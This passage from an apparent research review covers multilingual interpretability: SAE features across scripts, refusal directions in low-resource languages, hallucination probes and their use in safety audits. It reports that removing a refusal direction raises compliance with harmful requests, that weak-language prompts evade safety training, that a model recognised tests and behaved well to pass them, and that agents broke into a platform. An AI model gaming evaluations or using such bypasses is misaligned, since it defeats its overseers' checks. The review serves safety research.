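| Language only (Serbian and Russian, both Cyrillic) | 0.50 |
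| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning (English and an unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share three times as many features as unrelated sentences, and their overlap reaches 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. This is good evidence that many features respond to meaning. The pattern was similar in two smaller Gemma models and in Llama 3.1 8B, whose SAEs were trained differently.

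Karne then tested individual features with labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory. A feature qualified for a sentence if it was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and if its label described a topic and not, say, a spelling pattern. The miss rate for another version of the sentences is

miss rate = (feature–sentence pairs where the feature is inactive) / (all qualifying pairs).

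| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average rate for the two Serbian scripts is 30.1%, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. For example, a layer 40 feature labeled "musical instruments" was active on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about moving a bow, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. The features still carried a lot of information about meaning, since they were inactive on about 95% of unrelated sentences at layer 53.

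The comparison between English and Serbian probably exaggerates the gap. Karne chose features that were active on the English originals, so they were likely to be active on English paraphrases too. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because Karne used neither script to select the features. At layer 53, features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48.

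The rarity of Cyrillic text is a plausible reason for the misses at layer 53. A 2016 estimate by Serbia's domain registry put Serbian web text at about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic, but Karne had no counts from Gemma's training data. Tokenization could also contribute, because the Cyrillic sentences needed about 2.3 tokens per word and the Latin ones 2.0. Differences in token count explained only 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts, but that test averaged over all layers and all active features, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect on the layer 53 misses.

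A miss also doesn't always mean that the feature failed to detect its concept. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found the labeled concept at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. One feature labeled "emergency preparedness" had been active on an English sentence about negotiations with prisoners. In such cases, the label didn't explain the feature's activity even in English. The gap between scripts remained when Karne ignored the labels, so it reflects the features' behavior rather than their labels.

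The experiment has other limitations. A feature that was inactive at the last token might have been active earlier in the sentence, and a related feature might have taken its place. Serbian and Russian are also closely related, and 300 sentences is a small sample. The experiment doesn't establish whether Gemma represents the meaning of Cyrillic Serbian less well or the SAE fails to capture that meaning. Testing probes like those for Havering on both scripts would help separate these explanations.

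### Shared and language-specific features

According to Karne's summary, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found SAE features for grammatical concepts that are shared across very different languages. Verma and colleagues (2026), however, found that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script activated a largely different set of language-associated features.

That second result does not necessarily contradict the high overlap between the Serbian scripts, because Verma and colleagues examined features tied to particular languages, while Karne counted every active feature. Many languages also rarely appear in Latin letters in training data, whereas Serbian is routinely written in them.

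Andrylie and colleagues searched about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B using text in 15 languages. They counted a feature as specific to a language if it was active on more than 10% of that language's tokens and in at least 98% of that language's examples, and less than half as often in every other language. Only 540 features qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. This fits Karne's finding that Serbian miss rates rise in later layers.

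Suppressing a language's features made Llama worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages, so the model does use those features. But the 98% rule selects features that mark the language itself, so it can't be used to find a rare concept that appears mainly in, for example, Turkish text.

A shared feature might also be less active in a weaker language. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that were prominent when a model solved a math problem in English but not when it failed the same problem in another language. They then strengthened these features while the model worked in that language. On 311 problems, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 49.2% to 52.4% in Korean, from 48.2% to 49.2% in Thai and from 48.2% to 51.8% in Vietnamese. Its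 accuracy in English was 56.9%.

Strengthening random features as a control lowered accuracy in Korean and Thai, but raised it to 52.3% in Vietnamese, slightly more than the chosen features did. The gain from the chosen features in Korean was only ten problems. These results are only weak evidence that English reasoning features help in other languages.

### Recalling facts in other languages

Factual recall also seems to combine shared and language-specific steps. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024), Fierro and colleagues studied recall in ten languages and compared it with the mechanism known from English models. Information about the subject reached the end of the prompt in the later layers, as in English, but attention and the late MLPs both helped extract the answer.

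Fierro and colleagues also patched activations between prompts to find the layers at which information about the relation and the answer's language reaches the last token. In models that generate text from left to right, the relation arrived in earlier layers than the language. In mT5, which has a separate encoder and decoder, both arrived at similar layers. They conclude that the subject and relation have multilingual representations, while the extraction step is language-specific.

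On this account, a model given a Spanish prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue represents Merkel and "mother tongue" much as it would in English. It then identifies Spanish as the output language and extracts "alemán" instead of "German". A model could therefore encode the fact and still fail to extract the answer in Spanish.

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) reports that models under-use the English recall steps when they answer in other languages. Adding five worked examples in the question's language to the prompt strengthened both the transfer of the relation and the extraction of the answer, bringing them closer to English levels. The examples don't supply the missing fact, so some of the failures must come from recall rather than storage. This resembles the gap that Calderon and colleagues found for rare facts in English.

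### Refusal directions found in English

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have found that one direction in a model's activations largely controls this behavior in English. They estimate it by taking the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Weakening the direction makes the model refuse less often, and strengthening it has the opposite effect.

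Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether the English refusal direction works in other languages. They machine-translated English requests into 13 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance in all of them. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well.

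Even without any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with at most 29% in any other language. Wang and colleagues suggest that models are vulnerable in some languages because they don't clearly separate harmful from harmless requests, but their own scores fit this explanation poorly. Llama separated the two better in Yoruba (a score of 0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German.

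That study included only one clearly low-resource language. Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* The table gives the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-14B did not refuse.

| Language | No intervention | English direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 100% | – |
| Belarusian | 25% | 100% | 1% |
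| Bashkir | 88% | 98% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 99% | 43% |

The model rarely refused in Bashkir or Tajik even without intervention, which suggests that its safety training is weak in those languages. Adding the English refusal direction more than halved compliance, so the mechanism for refusing still works in both languages. This doesn't show that the model recognized the requests as harmful, because adding a refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

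Removing a direction can't raise compliance much when it is already 92%. Ivanova therefore measured the share of the remaining room that each intervention used:

effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before).

Ivanova concludes that directions estimated from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusal in any language, but this is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, an effect of 0.63, and had an effect of 0.30 in English. Removing the Bashkir direction had an effect of about 0.25 in Belarusian and almost none in English.

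Some of the weakness may come from how the directions were measured. Ivanova measured them at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one. The Bashkir direction was most similar to English around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. A method that measures every language at the best layer for English can therefore miss a signal at other layers. There may also be little refusal to measure. If a model almost never refuses in Tajik, the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests mostly reflects their topics.

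Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared directions without looking at the models' answers. Native speakers corrected translations of harmful requests into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and also rewrote them to fit local culture. The researchers then calculated

retained component = 100 × (*r*_English · *r*_other) / (*r*_English · *r*_English),

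where each *r* is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. A score of 100% means that the other language moves activations as far along the English direction as English does. These are the results for literal translations at layer 16.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
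| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

The culturally adapted prompts gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references don't explain the low scores. Swahili's scores range from −7.4% to 27.3%, which means the result depends on the model as well as the language. Reading every model at layer 16 may contribute to this variation, for the same reason as in Bashkir.

A model may still be able to tell harmful from harmless requests when the retained component is low. Suppose harmful English prompts score 100 points higher than harmless ones along the English direction, while harmful Twi prompts score only 6 points higher. A detector with a threshold set for Twi could still separate the two groups if scores within each group vary by only a point or two, but not if they vary by 30.

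### Can a model recognize harm without refusing?

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) estimated a harmfulness direction from ten languages with plenty of web text, then used it to score prompts in 23 languages. They report AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the models seldom refused.

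However, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages. If a model refuses prompts that score above 6, and harmful prompts score around 10 in English but 5 in Amharic, it will answer most of the harmful Amharic prompts. This could happen even if harmless Amharic prompts score around 1, which would make the two groups easy to tell apart.

Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each of six low-resource languages to reset the threshold. They then strengthened the direction for prompts that their classifier judged harmful and removed it for the others. Across three models, refusal of harmful requests rose from 44% to 67%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 10% to 13%. In Qwen, 68% of the remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had correctly identified as harmful but the model still answered, compared with 6% in Gemma.

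Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that this test was too easy because its harmless prompts looked nothing like the harmful ones. They trained a probe on English and tested it in nine other languages, first with similarly easy prompts. They then used XSTest, a benchmark whose safe requests, such as "How do I kill a stuck program?", resemble unsafe ones.

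The next table combines their probe results for Qwen2.5-7B with Aziz and colleagues' refusal rates for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Language | Qwen refuses harmful | Qwen refuses harmless | Gemma refuses harmful | Probe AUROC, easy | Probe AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 0% | 98% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 85% | 1% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 86% | 1% | 94% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
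| Chinese | 81% | 0% | 92% | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Arabic | 83% | 1% | 94% | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Vietnamese | – | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Hindi | 66% | 3% | 93% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | – | – | – | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 23% | 9% | 86% | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 4% | 5% | 73% | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Burmese | 30% | 8% | 55% | – | – |
| Khmer | 31% | 7% | 74% | – | – |
| Sinhala | 41% | 12% | 67% | – | – |
| Yoruba | 44% | 40% | 67% | – | – |

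In Amharic, the probe scores almost perfectly on the easy test but close to chance on the hard one. The results for Aya-Expanse-8B were similar. A probe can do well on the easy test by recognizing topics such as weapons, without distinguishing a dangerous request from a safe one on the same topic.

Balani and Panda also conclude that the models' own representation of harm breaks down, but this is less clear. For each test, they used the layer that worked best in English, which was layer 13 of 28 for the easy prompts and layer 23 for the hard ones. Later layers tend to be more language-specific, so some of the drop may come from probing a later layer. Testing the hard prompts at several layers in each language would show how much.

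Translation errors are another possible cause. A small translation model might turn "kill a stuck program" into a phrase about killing a living thing, making a safe prompt look unsafe. Balani and Panda checked translation quality by translating the prompts back into English and comparing the characters with the original. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, yet the probe lost 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Generally poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the Telugu loss, but the check doesn't measure whether the translations preserved the difference between safe and unsafe prompts.

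Tokenization may matter too. Qwen's tokenizer used about eight tokens per English word for Telugu and five for Amharic. After Balani and Panda accounted for tokenization and translation quality, the effect of a language's resource level was no longer statistically significant, but with only nine languages they couldn't separate the three causes. Hindi also needed about five tokens per English word but lost only 0.07.

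Training a probe on more languages may not be enough. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) retrained a harm probe on 6,000 prompts in each of ten languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, to check whether English-only training explained the probe's result on one test. Average AUROC fell by 0.006, with a rise for one of the four model families and a drop for the other three.

### Weak safety training or a failing tool?

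A model can detect harm and still not refuse, so a low refusal rate alone is weak evidence about an interpretability tool. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a model for English and Indian languages and found a harm signal in the middle layers that was shared across the languages but stronger in English. The changes that produced a refusal came later and were nearly perpendicular to that signal. A harm probe could therefore correctly flag a Hindi request that the model still answers.

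Refusal rates also vary by model. Gemma refused 86% of harmful Swahili requests and Qwen refused 23%, although Swahili's rarity on the web is the same in both cases. Differences in safety training or in how well the models understand Swahili could explain the gap.

A harmless answer may only mean that the model was confused, so researchers need to measure understanding separately. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the user's goal for 99% of English requests, but for only 10% to 48% of requests in four lower-resource languages. Real refusals made up 70% of the models' harmless answers in English, compared with 23% to 61% in six other languages. Many of the rest were unusable text or replies that avoided the question by objecting to the language.

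A confused model looks safe if the scoring rule counts harmful answers, but dangerous if the rule counts everything except refusals as compliance. Ivanova counted everything except refusals, so the 88% for Bashkir may include useless answers. Refusal rates can be misleading too. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 44% of harmful requests but also 40% of harmless ones, so most of its refusals probably had little to do with harm.

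Three measurements on the same prompts would separate the main causes. A researcher could first ask the model to explain each request in English. For the requests it explains correctly, they could train a probe in the target language to distinguish harmful prompts from closely matched harmless ones, and test it at every layer. If this probe works and the English probe doesn't, the problem is the English probe. If both work but the model rarely refuses, the problem is more likely its safety training. If neither works, the model may not represent the difference, or the target-language probe may have had too few training examples.

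Together, the studies of refusal and harm detection cover about 40 languages, including Greek, Hebrew, Persian, Georgian, Tamil and Tagalog as well as those already named. Karne's test of feature behavior covers only English, Russian and Serbian. Most of the harmful prompts were first written in English, so they leave out dangers an English speaker wouldn't think of.

Aziz and colleagues included one exception, the IndoSafety benchmark. Native speakers wrote or edited its prompts in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, and some of the prompts are about local religious tensions or separatist movements. The three models refused only 6% to 16% of the benchmark's prompts. These low rates can't be attributed to language alone, because the benchmark also covers subtler harms, such as misleading information, and Aziz and colleagues did not test the same prompts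 in English.

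## Detectors of truth and hallucination

A harm probe can pass an easy test by recognizing topics such as weapons, and probes for false answers have a similar weakness. Language models are wrong about obscure people far more often than about famous ones, so a probe could catch most wrong answers by detecting unfamiliar names. The evidence suggests that this accounts for much of these detectors' success. A test set full of obscure names can therefore make a detector look better than it is, which reverses the usual worry about test sets.

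### Training a probe to flag false answers

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a model. To train a hallucination probe, researchers usually start with questions whose answers they know, as Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, did. The model answers each question, and a second model marks the answers right or wrong. The researchers save the activation *h* from one layer at the end of each answer, and give it a score:

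score = *w* · *h* + *b*.

Training chooses the vector *w* and the number *b* that minimize the average of

log(1 + *e*^(−*y* × score)),

plus a penalty for large weights. Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so the loss is small when right answers score high and wrong ones score low. The finished probe flags every answer below a chosen threshold. It adds almost no cost, since the model computes *h* anyway.

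This procedure rewards any signal that separates right from wrong answers in the detector's training set. If nine out of ten wrong answers are about people who rarely appear in the language model's training data, the model's familiarity with a person is one such signal.

In longer texts, a detector also has to find which part is false. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) trained probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet labeled each item by checking it with a web search. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary.

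Hallucination labels may depend on popularity. Obeso and colleagues counted an item as hallucinated if the search either failed to support it or found too little information to decide. A true detail about a village schoolteacher could easily fall into the second group, and a probe trained on many such labels would learn to flag obscurity. Their biography prompts were about famous people, which limits the problem but leaves obscure people largely untested. When they planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labeling procedure caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. The rate of wrong flags could be higher for people without a Wikipedia page.

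### Features for known and unknown names

Models do have internal signals for whether they recognize a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for them with SAEs, mainly in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked the models about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The researchers then scored each SAE feature at the last token of the name:

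separation = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it).

For features that detect known names, the subtraction is reversed. The general feature of each kind is the one whose lowest separation across the four types is highest. In Gemma 2 2B, the general unknown-name feature is active for invented names such as the player Wilson Brown, the movie "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". A misspelled famous name, "Michael Joordan", also activates it.

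Ferrando and colleagues used 100 questions about unknown names to test the features' effects in the chat version of the model, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks information. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline almost every time. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. When they altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, refusals dropped sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

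The third test, removing the direction, is the most informative because it shows that the direction contributes to refusals in normal operation. To strengthen a feature, the researchers added a vector about twice as large as the activation, and a change that large might alter the model's behavior even if the model doesn't normally use the feature.

The features also affect recall. Some attention heads carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these heads attend less to the name, even for known names.

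These features don't detect truth, because they reflect the name rather than the answer. A model can recognize a celebrity and still be wrong about the celebrity's obscure spouse. Ferrando and colleagues also discarded names that met neither definition, which would include many that the model recognizes but knows little about. When they searched separately for a feature that distinguishes right from wrong answers, the best one in an older Gemma chat model had an AUROC of only 0.73. In ordinary text, that feature responds, for example, to a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

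Later work is consistent with this. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) describes such signals as measures of familiarity, not truth. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found SAE features for the wording of refusals but none that marked invented answers. One explanation is that the model declines by default and recognizing a name switches the default off. The model would then invent an answer when the default is wrongly switched off, without needing a separate signal for invention. But such a signal may still exist, and as with the London boroughs, the SAE dictionary may lack a feature for it.

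The familiarity signal is still useful for reducing hallucinations. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question ten times and called the question known if at least seven answers were right, or unknown if at least seven were wrong. They then trained one layer to move the activations for the two groups further apart. After training, the model attempted about 30% to 40% fewer of the unknown questions. Accuracy on known questions hardly changed on two of three question sets, but fell from 91% to 85% on PopQA, which has many rare subjects. Yang and colleagues point out that their direction reflects whether the model knows the *question*, since they read the activation before the model answers.

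### Wrong answers that look like recall

If detectors mostly measure familiarity, they should fail on wrong answers about familiar people. Cheang and colleagues tested this by asking LLaMA-3-8B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people in Wikidata. The model gave 3,506 right answers and 8,787 wrong ones.

They sorted the wrong answers by how much each one depended on the subject's name. For each prompt, they blocked attention to the name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They called an error *associated* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise. For example, saying that Obama was born in Chicago would be an associated error, because the model has often seen his name near the city's name. Saying that Brenda Johnston, an unknown person, was born in Portland would be an unassociated error. The model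 made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

The two kinds of error occur at very different rates for obscure and popular people:

| Subject's Wikipedia page views | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

One flaw in the sorting rule is its high threshold, since many correct answers must also depend on the name less than average. The rule may also fail to separate clues in a name from knowledge about the person. A model with no information about Jón Hallsteinsson might still guess that his mother is called Guðrún, because his name looks Icelandic. Blocking attention to the name would remove that clue and could change the guess a lot, so the error might count as associated.

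Part of the result also follows from the rule itself. Cheang and colleagues report that information flows from the name to the end of the prompt about as strongly for associated errors as for correct answers, but they acknowledge that this is expected because they used attention to define the groups. Two of their other findings depend less on the rule. Corrupting the activations at the name had a similar effect on associated errors and correct answers, and a weaker effect on unassociated errors. Those activations were also about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, but up to 5% smaller for unassociated errors.

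They then tested five detection signals. For each kind of error, they trained probes on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers and tested them on 200 of each. The last two signals in the table are single numbers. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
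| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views, in the last row, contain no information about the model or its answer, yet they detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the best probe. The sorting did not use them, whereas a probe at the last token reads an activation that depends directly on how much information arrived from the name. Page views are useless for detecting associated errors, but the best probe is better than chance at 0.69. The activations therefore seem to carry some information about correctness beyond familiarity, though not enough for a reliable detector. The last-token probe showed the same gap on Mistral 7B, scoring 0.63 for associated errors and 0.92 for unassociated ones.

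Training a model to decline questions has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its answers to 1,000 others that it had got right. It then declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly. The last two rates are so close that the model had evidently not learned to tell associated errors from correct answers. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that had led to them only to 33%.

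Other studies examine errors that rarity alone can't explain. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) looks at cases where a model has learned the facts behind each part of a question but gives the wrong name when the parts appear together. It focuses on how strongly the competing names are associated with words in the prompt. *HACK* (2025) uses altered prompts, including some with deliberate typos, to induce errors about facts that a model has demonstrably learned. A familiarity signal would be little help in detecting either kind of error.

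### How obscure names can flatter a detector

The mix of errors in a test set can change a detector's score even if the detector stays the same. Because AUROC compares random pairs of wrong and correct answers, a test set with two kinds of error and one set of correct answers has an overall AUROC that is an average, weighted by how common each kind is:

pooled AUROC = (share associated × AUROC for associated) + (share unassociated × AUROC for unassociated).

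Suppose a detector scores 0.60 on associated errors and 0.90 on unassociated ones, which is roughly in line with the LLaMA results. In the least popular group, 1 of every 95 errors is associated, so the pooled score is

(1 × 0.60 + 94 × 0.90) / 95 ≈ 0.90.

In the most popular group, 14 of every 48 errors are associated, so it is

(14 × 0.60 + 34 × 0.90) / 48 ≈ 0.81.

A developer who tested the detector on errors about obscure people would report 0.90 and barely notice that it misses associated errors. For users who mostly ask about famous people, the detector would score closer to 0.81. Obscure examples therefore hide a problem with famous ones, the reverse of the danger for circuits and fact storage.

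In Cheang and colleagues' data, most correct answers are about popular subjects and most errors are about obscure ones. A detector that uses only page views can therefore get a high AUROC on the whole set, although its AUROC would be exactly 0.5 among people with equal page views. Calculating AUROC separately within narrow popularity bands would remove this advantage.

It would also show how a detector can fail on the least popular people. About five of every 100 answers about them are correct. A detector that flagged all 100 would be right about 95% of the time, but it would reject every correct answer, including the schoolteacher's birthplace if the model got it right.

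### A detector that works on less popular people

Some detectors do hold up when popularity can't do much of the work. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, trained a small network on a model's activations to score each claim in a longer answer. They tested it on 200 biographies written by Qwen3-14B:

| Monthly page views | Biographies | Average uncertainty label | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
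| Over 100,000 | 52 | 0.29 | 0.953 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 84 | 0.32 | 0.951 |
| Under 10,000 | 64 | 0.31 | 0.937 |

The detector lost less than two points on the least popular people. Its uncertainty labels came from sampling 20 further answers to the same prompt and calculating

uncertainty = (samples that contradict the claim) / (samples that support or contradict it).

In the training data, uncertainty averaged 0.16 for the most popular people and 0.48 for the least popular. The test set was balanced by uncertainty, so its averages are nearly equal and a person's popularity does little to predict uncertainty. Each biography also averages about 25 claims, and the detector has to distinguish between these claims even though they are all about the same person. This is good evidence that activations contain more than a signal of how familiar the subject is.

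But the labels measure agreement between samples rather than truth. If all 20 samples gave Chicago as Obama's birthplace, the label would be 0 and the detector would be scored as correct for treating the claim as certain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can't capture errors that repeat across samples. Many associated errors probably do repeat. When Cheang and colleagues used agreement between sampled answers as a detector, its AUROC was 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

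Five human annotators judged 2,000 claims from across the benchmark, and 5.8% of those with the lowest uncertainty labels were false. The detector was still useful by this stricter standard, since discarding the 20% of claims it rated most uncertain cut the error rate from 18.6% to 10.5%. Zhang and colleagues did not report the human results by popularity. Their least popular group included anyone with up to 10,000 page views a month, so it could include people much better known than someone with no page.

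The two studies are therefore compatible. A detector can recognize uncertain claims about both popular and less popular people and still miss the false claims that a model makes consistently. To measure these misses, a researcher could collect right and wrong answers about the same person, label them against reliable sources, and report results by popularity and type of error. Using the same person for both right and wrong answers would prevent the detector from succeeding just by recognizing the name.

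### Transfer between tasks

A probe that detects truth in general should work on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. Azizian and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of seven question sets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and math, and tested each probe on the others. Probes transferred well among three sets of factual questions, but most other combinations failed. Probes trained on six sets also did much worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself.

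Familiarity could explain part of this pattern. It would help a detector on any set of factual questions, but not on arithmetic such as "37 + 15 = 53", which contains no unfamiliar name. Azizian and colleagues did not test this explanation. Obeso and colleagues' probes, trained only on made-up entities and trivia answers, also detected wrong answers to math problems, which suggests that familiarity is not the full explanation.

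Azizian and colleagues concluded that truth has a different direction in each task, partly because most of their probes' directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0). Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues dispute that inference in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026). Activations vary along relatively few directions, so two probes can differ greatly along the others and still give almost the same scores. When they weighted directions by how much the activations vary along them, similarity predicted 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

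Ying and colleagues' probes for Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. The probes mostly failed when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Yet a single probe trained on all the kinds of data worked well on each. They conclude that general and specialized truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one kind of data picks up a mixture of them.

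This doesn't refute the earlier study's practical warning, because the combined probe was trained on examples of every kind of data in the test, whereas Azizian and colleagues withheld one task completely. A general direction may exist, but a developer still needs to find it without examples of the cases that matter.

High transfer scores can mislead too. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe for lies that transfers perfectly among geography, science and history, but the paper used only 12 facts from each subject and notes that the probe may have learned the shared template.

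The choice of layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes were almost perfect from layer 4 of 32. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that they ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones.

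Poulis and colleagues take this as a sign that probes from early layers capture surface features of a sentence. These probes may detect whether the city and the country belong together. If so, the true sentence that Paris is not in Australia would look false because Paris and Australia don't belong together. That would resemble the confusion over Obama and Chicago, where a strong association looks like a fact. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well, so the model must represent more than association by those layers.

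These probes classified statements that the researchers had written, so the results may not carry over to a model's own mistakes. Even a perfect probe for what a model treats as true would miss errors that the model has learned as facts. If the training text gave the wrong birthplace for the schoolteacher, the probe would mark that birthplace as true.

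## What this means for safety audits

In a safety audit, researchers examine a model for dangerous behavior, such as deceiving its users or helping with an attack, usually before release. Some auditors now look at the model's internal activations as well as its answers. They have mostly developed their tools on common or staged examples, but the cases they most need to find are rare and may look different from those examples. A detector developed this way can therefore pass its tests and still miss much of the behavior the audit is meant to find.

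### How far developers rely on interpretability

Probes take less compute to run than the other tools. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that they add about 4 milliseconds. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire describes probes that detect when a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

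Auditors also search SAE dictionaries for features that are active when a model misbehaves. In a 2025 exercise, teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights, March '25*, SAE features were among the most effective tools, but keyword searches worked only if the auditors knew what to look for.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks but now gives more weight to safety work that could produce results within 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less. The change includes newer tools that translate activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic's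 production monitors already build on these tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

Interpretability has already changed the result of at least one audit. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. After researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognizing tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

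Other investigations have not used interpretability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Investigators from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. In *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), the blogger James Henry reports that he searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them.

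### Turning activations into text

The best-documented translation tool is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first receives a single activation *h* and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the activation. Training minimizes the average of

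‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

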